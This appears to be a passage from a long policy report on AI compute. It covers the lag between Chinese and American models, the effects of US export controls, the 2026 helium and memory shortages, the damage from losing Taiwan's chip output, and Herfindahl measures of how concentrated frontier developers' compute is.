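Researchers usually measure the lag by counting the months between an American model reaching a score on a set of benchmarks and a Chinese model matching it. Using this method with its capabilities index, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. The advocacy group America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* also gives a lead of about seven months. Wang estimates six to nine months but gives no method, and Chan summarizes benchmark results as showing a lag of "several months or more". In November 2026, the commentator Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, described the lead as growing from between three and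 six months to nine.

These figures are imprecise because they count only released models, and developers can train models to do well on the benchmarks that the index uses. A seven-month lag also means a larger capability gap when AI improves faster. If the pace of progress has doubled since 2024, the same lag now means a gap twice as large.

A steady lag is surprising given the gap in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart. At that rate, a Chinese lab relying only on its own research would take a year to make the progress an American lab makes in a little over six months, and would fall almost six months further behind each year. The lag has not grown nearly that fast since 2023. Chinese developers must therefore have gained almost as much from other sources as from their own research, whether from published methods,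 returning researchers or copying. So the controls may have slowed Chinese research a lot without making the lag much longer.

Chinese developers say a shortage of chips seriously limits them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Feith reports similar public statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. These executives have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage gives them an excuse for weaker models, but they also have reason to reassure investors and officials that they can manage without American chips.

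The most specific estimate comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the company, who say that Moonshot now releases a major model about every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. If the interval depended only on research speed, and speed followed the square root of compute, Moonshot would have to lose three quarters of its compute for the interval to double. If the interval were simply the time a fixed amount of computing takes, losing half would be enough. Either loss is plausible for a startup that rents much of its compute abroad. Large companies such as Alibaba, which have more chips in China, should lose a smaller share.

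Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It had not done so by late November, and one of the newspaper's sources said the new compute rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

Some people argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less computing power. The best-known example is DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments and research.

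Scarcity explains some of DeepSeek's engineering. The H800 moves data between chips more slowly than the H100, so DeepSeek's programmers wrote low-level code that reserved part of each chip to manage those transfers. American labs with H100s had little reason to do this work.

Much of the saving, however, was available to any developer. Software efficiency has improved about three- to fourfold a year, so a developer that matches an American model seven months later should need only about half as much training compute (3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9 and 4^(7/12) ≈ 2.2), or about a quarter if software improves tenfold a year. A Chinese model that matches an older American one with half the compute is therefore to be expected, and only savings beyond that are evidence that scarcity helped.

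DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can use them on many more chips. CNAS (2025) argues that efficiency gains like these leave compute as important as before.

Z.AI's recent work is better evidence that chip shortages push labs to use compute more efficiently. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, the company released GLM-5.4, which uses an existing model with 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. A developer with enough chips for the larger model would have had less reason to have its researchers work on the smaller one. But a shortage also reduces the number of experiments a lab can run, and nobody has compared efficiency across labs with different amounts of compute in a way that separates these effects.

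Chinese developers have also saved compute by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The most disputed case is Moonshot's Kimi K3. It came close to leading American systems in July 2026 despite Moonshot's limited compute, according to Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable model and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports. If he is right about the chips, K3 needed more American hardware than its admirers assumed and is weaker evidence that scarce compute helps developers.

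Several researchers rejected the charge of copying, citing the lack of public evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The America First Policy Institute argues that the steady lag between American and Chinese models is evidence of copying, because each Chinese release would follow a few months after an American model became available to distill. Published research could produce the same pattern, since it also reaches Chinese developers with a delay. Z.AI's experience is stronger evidence for the institute's view. A source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused GLM-5.5's delay, which suggests that Z.AI's plans depended on American models' outputs. Anthropic has urged Washington to act against distillation and tighten chip controls, and it would gain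 commercially from both.

The American labs strengthened their safeguards at about the same time as Washington restricted rented compute. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change caused it. Comparing developers that have many chips at home with startups such as Moonshot that rent abroad could help, because the compute rule affects the first group less, while better safeguards should affect both.

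### Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and push China towards self-reliance. This is partly true. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has a strong reason to buy Huawei's and adapt its software to them, and Huawei can use the revenue to improve its next chip. Huawei had sold 1.5 million Ascend chips by March 2026, and the three AI buildings already running at Horinger use almost only Ascend chips.

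The controls on manufacturing equipment limit how many chips Huawei can make. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the machines that print the finest patterns and is stuck at a 7-nanometer process, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips on a much more advanced process. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's products to improve a lot by 2030 but doubt it will catch up with Nvidia, because the controls restrict the most important ways of increasing its output.

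Huawei's early sales are also weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make than they seem. Despite the controls, TSMC unknowingly made many processors that ended up with Huawei. RAND estimates that these gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s, while all the Ascend chips sold by March 2026 equal roughly 0.9 million H100s. If both estimates are right, processors from Taiwan could have supplied most of those sales, though SMIC certainly made some. Huawei also relied on stockpiled foreign memory. Once these stocks run out, its output will show more clearly what Chinese factories can do.

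The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so part of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls. When Washington reopened H20 sales in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying, which suggests that selling China more chips would not have stopped the effort either. Rhodium describes a government willing to give up American chips to build its own industry.

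CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that controls can only delay advanced Chinese chipmaking, since China has the money and engineers to achieve it eventually. This is probably right in the long run. But a delay of several years could matter a great deal if AI systems, which run on chips, soon do much of AI research.

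## What happens to AI development when chip production or materials are disrupted?

An export control leaves more chips for buyers outside the restricted country, but when a factory stops or runs out of materials, the world has fewer chips. The industry went through two large shortages in 2026. War in the Gulf cut off about a third of the world's helium, but AI chip production continued. Demand from AI data centers also caused a memory shortage, which left less for phone and computer makers. Both times, companies supplying AI could outbid other users. Outbidding them would help much less if Taiwan's factories stopped, because almost nobody else makes AI processors.

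### The helium shock

Chip factories use helium because it carries heat away quickly and doesn't react with other materials. When a machine etches a circuit into a silicon wafer, it passes helium between the wafer and its holder to keep the wafer from overheating or warping. Factories also use helium to find leaks in vacuum chambers, since its atoms escape through holes too small for other gases. A physicist told Marketplace that neon could do the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Helium is a by-product of natural gas, so producers can't easily make more when its price rises.

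Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. On February 28, 2026, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, where Qatar liquefies its gas and extracts helium. The state company stopped production and on March 2 declared force majeure, which released it from its contracts. The Strait of Hormuz closed to most shipping, stranding about 200 special helium containers nearby. Liquid helium slowly warms and escapes, so it usually has to reach the customer within 45 days.

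South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026). TrendForce puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at about 30 percent, but Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026) reports that Qatar supplies nearly 88 percent of the island's rare-gas imports. Hsiao's figure covers more gases than helium and excludes domestic supply, but these differences can hardly explain the whole gap. If the higher figure is right, Taiwan was more exposed than South Korea.

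Reports of helium stockpiles also varied. TrendForce reported about six months' supply at Samsung and SK hynix and more than two months' at TSMC. A consultant quoted by Tom's Hardware thought chip makers could store only about six weeks' worth. Some of the larger figures may include gas that suppliers hold for their customers.

Helium suppliers began rationing in March. They first cut deliveries to balloon sellers and some laboratories, while protecting hospitals, chip makers, aerospace and nuclear energy, according to ChemAnalyst's *Helium Supplies Tighten, Forcing Prioritization Toward Critical Industries*. A few chip makers were still affected, including Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, which makes chips far simpler than AI processors. One of Polar's three suppliers cut its allocation.

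Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, correctly forecast that the war would barely affect chip sales. The most alarming forecasts that spring had chip factories running short of helium within weeks and its price rising from about $500 to $2,000 per thousand cubic feet. Hutcheson looked at nine earlier disasters in the chip supply chain, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. Over the following year, chip revenue and the number of chips sold were both slightly above trend on average. However, nine cases are few, and an industry-wide average can hide the loss of one kind of chip.

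### What happened to chip output

The helium disruption lasted longer than optimists had hoped. Russia restricted its helium exports in April, and China followed with a temporary ban on July 10 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). In late June, Qatar was preparing to ship gas again while American and Iranian officials discussed peace, but its helium exports were still "severely curtailed" in October, when the United States added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Marketplace described the supply as still cut off on November 6.

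Helium became more expensive, but for most buyers the increase was far smaller than the worst forecasts. Spot prices more than doubled early in the war, and Japan's largest supplier raised its prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

Chip makers reported almost no lost production. Ten weeks into the war, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on sales or output. TSMC said in June that it expected no significant impact, and a chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November had heard of no plant closures.

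Official Korean data mostly show the same pattern, though they fluctuate from month to month. Chip output rose 19.2 percent in September, mainly because factories made more memory, according to The Korea Times' *Sept. industrial output growth hits 15-yr high on chips* (2026). It fell 7.4 percent in October but was still at its third-highest level on record, according to 최 (2026) in *한달 전 19% 증가한 반도체 생산, 10월엔 7% 하락*, so October output was about 10 percent above August's. A data ministry official attributed the October fall to comparison with an unusually strong September.

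Output had also dropped 10 percent in May, according to Prokerala's *Industrial output, retail sales, facility investment fall in S. Korea* (2026). The timing would fit a helium shortage, but monthly figures often swing this much, and the Korean companies should still have had ample helium in stock.

South Korea's chip exports reached a record $63 billion in November, up 265 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Most of that rise came from higher memory prices, so the export figure is a poor measure of chip output.

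### Can chip factories simply outbid everyone else?

In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argued that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't interrupt AI chip production, because chip makers could outbid other users of helium and power. This was the informed opinion of an economist who described helium as outside his expertise. His prediction matched the outcome, and a rough calculation suggests why.

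Chip makers use about a quarter of the world's helium, which before the war came to about 48 million cubic metres (1.7 billion cubic feet) a year. That much helium costs about $840 million at $500 per thousand cubic feet, and would cost $3.4 billion at $2,000, the worst price forecast. DRAM makers alone took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so even at the higher price, a year's helium for all chip makers would cost less than 2 percent of one quarter's DRAM revenue. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that makes older and less profitable chips, expected that securing its supplies would lower its profit margin by half a percentage point.

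When chip makers outbid other users for helium, those users also have to make do with less. If the world lost a third of its helium and chip makers kept all of theirs, everyone else would have 44 percent less. The actual cut was probably smaller because suppliers held large reserves. Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* quotes a Moody's supply-chain analyst who says that existing storage caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. He still thinks the industry was resilient mainly because of its ability to pay.

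On-site recycling also helped. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson.

The strongest evidence for Epoch AI's argument comes from the autumn. Six months of stock would have run out around the end of August, yet Korean factories produced more in September and October than in August. By then they were buying elsewhere, and the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chip makers now depend on the United States instead of Qatar, so their supply is still at risk from relying on one country (Wang, 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*). The United States produces over 40 percent of the world's helium, so losing its supply would be worse than losing Qatar's.

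Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to electricity. The closure stopped about 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70 percent. TSMC used 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but its power bill was about $3 billion, less than 3 percent of revenue, so it would still make a profit if power prices rose tenfold. Data centers use more power for each dollar they earn, and Epoch AI expected some planned projects in Europe and Asia to fail. It also thought AI companies might lose some of their Gulf investors because of the war, but judged that money, tens of billions of dollars a year, to be significant rather than critical.

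A chip maker short of helium could also make fewer cheap chips. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* described this as a greater danger than a shutdown, because AI chips earn the most and chip makers would cut them last. Chip makers did cut production of consumer memory in 2026, but not because of a helium shortage.

### The memory shortage

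Demand from AI data centers, rather than a tariff, export control or accident, caused the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026. The shortage is still the best recent evidence of who gets chips when there are too few, because buyers compete for them in the same way whatever the cause.

High-bandwidth memory uses factory capacity that could be used for ordinary memory. Each chip in a stack needs room for vertical wires, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as DDR5, the standard memory in computers and servers. If a factory making 100 wafers of DDR5 switches 15 of them to high-bandwidth memory, its DDR5 output falls by 15 percent. Those 15 wafers hold only as many bits as 5 wafers of DDR5, so the factory's total output of bits falls by 10 percent.

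The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 to $48 in the eleven months to September 2026 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). It reached $51 in November, but by then the monthly increases had become small (박, 2026, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*). The overall rise is much larger than that of 1988.

Phone and computer makers bore much of the shortage. Phone and computer shipments each fell about 20 percent in the third quarter, although memory makers shipped slightly more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Apple raised the starting price of its newest Pro phones by $100 and then reportedly cut component orders. The shortage also hurt Samsung's phone business, even though Samsung is the world's largest memory company. Its mobile division lost money in the same quarter that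 the company as a whole earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion.

AI companies also got less memory than they wanted. Memory remained the main limit on AI chip production, and ordinary memory began to compete seriously with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for wafers. Counterpoint's research director put ordinary DRAM at about $2 a gigabit in October, with HBM4, the newest generation, heading towards $4. At those prices, if HBM4 needs three times the wafer space per gigabit, a wafer of ordinary memory brings in about 50 percent more revenue than a wafer of HBM4. This may help explain why SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary memory in 2026, and why HBM made up a smaller share of DRAM revenue in the third quarter even though its sales nearly doubled.

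To match ordinary memory at $2 a gigabit, HBM4 would have to sell for about $6 a gigabit, or more with the extra cost of stacking. Nvidia's Rubin chip carries 288 gigabytes, so its memory would cost about $13,800 instead of $9,200. Nvidia could pay this and still make a large profit on a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. AI companies also create some of the demand for ordinary memory, because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run much of their work on conventional servers.

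Buyers have tried to protect themselves with advance contracts. These cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Herbst. But contracts don't always guarantee delivery, and small buyers are the first to go short. Gerry Chen, who runs the small Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said in November that his suppliers were not delivering enough under their contracts, so he was buying the rest on the spot market for 30 to 50 percent more.

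Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by about two years. Chen expects the shortage to be worst until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. SK hynix says the shortage will last until 2030. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and notes that every past memory boom ended once the new supply arrived. These are opinions, and a memory maker has a reason to predict a long shortage if it wants customers to sign long contracts. Howell (2026) raises the possibility in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the later danger may be too much memory.

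In a memory shortage, AI chip designers can outbid phone and computer makers for DRAM as long as those makers still use a lot of it. If AI already used most of the world's DRAM, a factory fire or an export ban in Korea would reduce AI chip output almost directly.

### China's mineral controls

China makes about 98 percent of the world's newly produced gallium and more than half of its refined germanium, and it dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets and coatings. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced much wider rules, including case-by-case review of rare earths that foreign companies use to make advanced chips.

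The measured effects of China's export controls on chip materials have been on prices. European prices of gallium and germanium had more than doubled by late 2025. The price of yttrium oxide, made from one of the seven rare earths China restricted in April 2025, rose more than fortyfold that year. Chip factories use yttrium to coat the inside of etching machines. None of the large makers of AI chips has reported stopping production because of the controls.

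This is partly because factories need little of either metal, so they can pay a high price for it, as with helium. AI processors are silicon, with germanium only in very thin layers. Gallium goes mainly into radio chips, lasers and power electronics, some of which data centers use. Traders also rerouted metal through other countries. In 2024, the US Geological Survey modeled a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports and estimated that it would reduce American GDP by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent.

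Rare earth shortages are more dangerous because they affect the supply of chipmaking machines. Lithography systems use motors with rare-earth magnets to move wafers, and a manufacturer that could not get the magnets would deliver fewer systems. This would affect chip factories only when they wanted to expand or needed spare parts, so a ban could do a lot of damage if it lasted years but would do little within months.

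So far, China's mineral export controls have changed American policy more than they have slowed chip production. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in October 2025, China suspended its newest rules and its ban on gallium and germanium exports for about a year. Washington suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Rhodium Group still lists fear of Chinese retaliation among the reasons it doesn't expect Washington to enforce strict chip controls. If that is right, the mineral controls have helped Chinese AI developers get chips without reducing American developers' supply.

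### Losing Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Bloomberg Economics, which modeled five scenarios for the dispute between China and Taiwan. In the worst scenario, a war between the United States and China, the world economy loses $10.6 trillion in the first year, about 9.6 percent of global GDP. American GDP falls 6.6 percent, China's 11 percent and South Korea's 23 percent.

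These results depend heavily on the economists' assumptions. They based their figure of 40 percent for Taiwan's own loss on other modern wars, and assumed the fighting would last a year, although they thought a few months plausible. For the other losses, they estimated how far chip supply would fall and assumed that production of anything containing chips would fall in proportion.

| Assumption | Blockade of Taiwan | War between the US and China |
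|---|---|---|
| Fall in output of phones and other advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Fall in output of cars, home electronics and similar goods | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs both ways | stops |
| Jump in expected stock-market volatility | 2 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |

The model leaves out stockpiles, which would reduce the damage, as well as a Chinese ban on minerals and a crash in AI shares, either of which would increase it. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15 percent. Bloomberg Economics also judges that war is probably not imminent but is becoming more likely, a view that doesn't come from the model.

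Bloomberg's model does not estimate the effect on AI developers, but they would lose more than 60 percent of their new chips, because TSMC makes most AI processors and packages most of them in Taiwan. If an earthquake damaged only the factories making processors, work already under way would continue to supply finished chips for up to four months. A blockade would trap that work on the island, so deliveries would stop almost at once. Taiwan also imports the gas that generates 30 to 40 percent of its electricity and stores only about 11 days' supply, so even undamaged factories could lose power in a blockade.

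Processors would replace memory as the scarce part. SK hynix would have nowhere to send most of its high-bandwidth memory, and phone makers would have plenty of ordinary memory but few processors. AI developers would gain very little by outbidding other users, because Apple and the other big buyers of advanced chips would have lost access to the same factories.

Replacing lost production in Taiwan would take years. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips, but designers would have to adapt their chips to a different manufacturing process, which usually takes more than a year, and neither company has much spare capacity. Building a new factory in the United States takes over three years. Replacing TSMC's most advanced lithography machines would take about three years of ASML's entire output, since ASML ships only several dozen a year and TSMC has bought well over a hundred. TSMC's Arizona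 plant could keep making processors if it still had materials and engineers, but most of the packaging is done in Taiwan.

Developers would still have the chips they already owned or rented. The lab in the earlier example planned to triple both its compute and its software efficiency in a year. If no new chips arrived, its research would run at 58 percent of the planned speed by the end of the year and average about 73 percent over the year. Its training runs would also stop growing. The lab would make a little over a third of its planned progress in the first year and about a fifth in the second. These estimates assume that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. If AI can improve itself on existing chips, the loss would be smaller.

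The largest developers could postpone the problem by taking over chips that others now use. If they started with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, they could grow at most fivefold, which would take about 14 months at a fourfold annual rate. They would run out of willing sellers long before they had all the world's chips, and some of the chips would fail each year without replacement.

A war would probably not let China catch up quickly in compute. The United States has about seven times as much as China, and Chinese companies would lose access to the chips they rent abroad. Even if Huawei then made four million chips in a year, the generous figure the Council on Foreign Relations used for 2027, the United States would still have about four and a half times as much compute. Huawei would probably make fewer. Bloomberg Economics assumes that lost materials and shipping would leave China's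 own industry 30 percent short of chips.

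## Do chip shocks leave AI in the hands of fewer companies?

Chip shocks can concentrate AI, because a shortage hurts companies without long-term contracts or cheap credit more than it hurts the largest ones. So far, though, concentration among American developers has come mostly from the cost of building frontier models. Export controls matter more for concentration worldwide, because they limit how much compute Chinese rivals can gather.

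### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and the 1989 memory market scores 1,100 (0.11 with shares as fractions). The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and a merger that adds more than 100 points to such a market as probably harmful.

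Suppose four buyers each take a quarter of the world's AI chips. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the percentage shares, is 4 × 25² = 2,500. A shortage then halves the purchases of two buyers, while the other two have firm contracts and receive their full orders. The shares become 33.3, 33.3, 16.7 and 16.7 percent, and the index rises to about 2,780. If the shortage had halved everyone's purchases, the index would have stayed at 2,500, so a shock concentrates the market only if it affects some buyers more than others. The effect is smaller when chips that buyers already own are counted. If each buyer already owned as many chips as it had planned to buy, the index for all their chips would rise only to about 2,550.

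The table applies the index to the compute that the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
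| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |

The total is about 2,220, slightly above the 2,000 for five equal companies. If DeepMind's compute were at the top of its range, the total would be about 2,450.

The result depends on which companies count as the market. The five developers used about 38 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, and they add only about 330 points to the index when it covers all of that compute. Ownership is more concentrated than use. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 and Meta about 10 percent. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, they hold 71 percent, which puts the index for ownership at 1,150 or more.

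### How a shock favors large companies

A long-term supply contract fixes the price and gives the buyer a place in the queue. Companies that rent compute by the hour pay the market price, which rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI attributes the rise mainly to heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. After the rise, a small developer with a fixed budget could afford about 23 percent fewer hours.

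Anthropic itself had too little compute under contract. It bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter (Makhana Mornings, *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*, 2026). That was about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure, which rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue. Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (reported in Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but would have made a profit without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A developer without such reserves would have had to turn customers away or cut research.

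Anthropic has since contracted for far more compute. By November 10 its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, totaled $900.9 billion and ran to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after September, an average of nearly $18 billion a quarter, which is almost twice what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Few companies could convince a supplier that they will pay this much.

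These contracts carry risks for both sides. Kahn worries in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that customers can leave at any time while Anthropic's bills continue for years. If the shortage ended in a glut, a rival that had waited would pay less. But Anthropic has some protection, because $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or come with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Smaller suppliers bear much of the risk. The industry analyst Nick Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a specialist cloud company, because Lambda missed a lease deadline. Up to $44.6 billion of business with Nscale, another specialist cloud company, depends on financing that is not yet in place.

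Smaller clouds also pay more to borrow. According to Patience, the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist clouds, yield around 15 percent. If a trade shock delays a delivery by three months, a company that has already borrowed at 15 percent pays interest equal to 3.75 percent of its investment during the delay, compared with 1.25 percent for one that borrowed at 5 percent. Nvidia has helped smaller clouds before, but in November it described its future support as "disciplined and selective". It will back them only once they have their own financing and working capacity.

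Scarcity can also lead a developer that is behind to rent out its chips. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's analyst suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. Based on the December figures, moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the index for the five developers from 2,220 to about 2,360. A merger that caused the same increase would worry the American authorities. Demand for AI caused the shortage behind this deal, but a trade shock that made chips equally scarce would create the same incentive.

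### Rules that are easier for large companies

The November export rule explicitly favours American companies, which need no licence for advanced chips in Malaysia and the four other countries the rule singles out. The exemption, which also covers companies with a US parent, applies only if the seller files reports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a US licence to buy chips that Microsoft can install in the same city without one. Some Malaysian customers will probably rent from Microsoft instead, which would increase the largest owners' share of compute.

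The limit on serving Chinese customers applies to American clouds too. A data center must find out who owns its customers, directly and indirectly, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule counts those sites as one. Much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. If compliance cost $3 million a year, it would equal 10 percent of the price of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, but only 0.02 percent of the price of 500,000. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on smaller clouds, and the bureau is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027.

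The same rule may concentrate AI development in fewer companies within China. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, so a Chinese group with a large shopping or social media business can keep renting foreign chips for that work. The group can then use more of its chips in China to develop models. A startup such as Moonshot, which has no such business, gains nothing from the exemption.

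Tariff exemptions have not yet had a comparable effect, because almost no American AI company pays the January duty. If Washington adopts a wider tariff, the effect on smaller companies would depend on who holds the exemption. If a foundry such as TSMC earned one for everything it makes, a small chip designer would benefit as much as Nvidia. If each importer had to earn its own by investing in American factories, only the largest could afford it.

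### Designing one's own chips

About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs, while the other large owners rely mainly on Nvidia. Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on those TPUs, so it would also pay less under a broad tariff. If an Nvidia chip costs $30,000 and Google pays its suppliers $15,000 for an equally fast chip, a 25 percent duty would add $7,500 to the first and $3,750 to the second. Designing its own chips would help Google little if TSMC's factories stopped.

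Designing chips takes years and pays off only for a company that will use a great many of them. Startups that sell chips to others remain small. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the research papers that mention each company's chips. Groq led the startups with 264 papers, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's count, and Nvidia then bought Groq.

### What export controls did to American chip makers

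Critics argue that export controls take away Chinese sales that pay for American research. If so, the controls would weaken Nvidia and its American rivals and might leave room for foreign competitors.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, provide the most careful evidence that controls hurt suppliers. They collected the dates on which Washington put Chinese companies on its export restriction lists and used a database of business relationships to find those companies' American suppliers. They compared the suppliers' share returns, from ten days before a listing to twenty days after, with the returns predicted by each share's usual relationship to the wider market. Across 250 events and 156 suppliers from 2010 to 2022, the shares fell 2.5 percent on average relative to that prediction, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier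 and about $130 billion in total.

They also compared the accounts of affected suppliers with those of other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to the other exporters, affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment 6.6 percent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Spending on plant and equipment did not fall significantly. Many suppliers also stopped selling to Chinese companies that were not on any list, perhaps fearing that the goods would be resold, and they did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

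These results provide little evidence about AI chips, because the sample covers every industry and ends in 2022, when the AI chip controls had just begun. The accounting comparison also leaves out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This biases the sample towards companies that the controls hurt badly, although Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results when they include those cases.

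CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers only chip companies, the 30 in a leading chip-share index. It uses managers' statements to investors to identify which companies the controls affected, and compares research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, both affected and unaffected companies raised research spending by about 30 percent. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised it by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent.

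The controls almost certainly did not cause that difference. Washington restricted the chips and machines that go into AI data centers just as demand for them took off, so the affected companies were also the ones gaining most from the boom. CSIS also mentions government subsidies, customers and suppliers that kept working together, and the high profits of companies that dominate their markets. The study is also biased toward successful companies because it uses the index's members as of September 2024, and a company that had done badly since 2022 might have dropped out. It shows that research kept growing under the controls, but cannot show how much faster it would have grown without them.

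ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a far more drastic case, in which American chip companies lose the whole Chinese market and spend less on research because their revenue falls. In the model, sales fall by $77 billion at first and research spending by 24 percent, or about $14 billion, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*. South Korean companies would pick up $21 billion of the sales and Chinese companies $9 billion. On these figures, the cut in research spending would equal about 18 percent of the lost sales.

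However, as long as factories are full and other buyers are waiting, Nvidia can sell the AI chips it cannot sell to China elsewhere. For the same reason, TSMC lost little by dropping Huawei. ITIF's argument applies better to makers of ordinary chips and chipmaking machines, and it would apply to Nvidia if the shortage ended. So far, export controls do not seem to have weakened Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips.

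### What works against concentration

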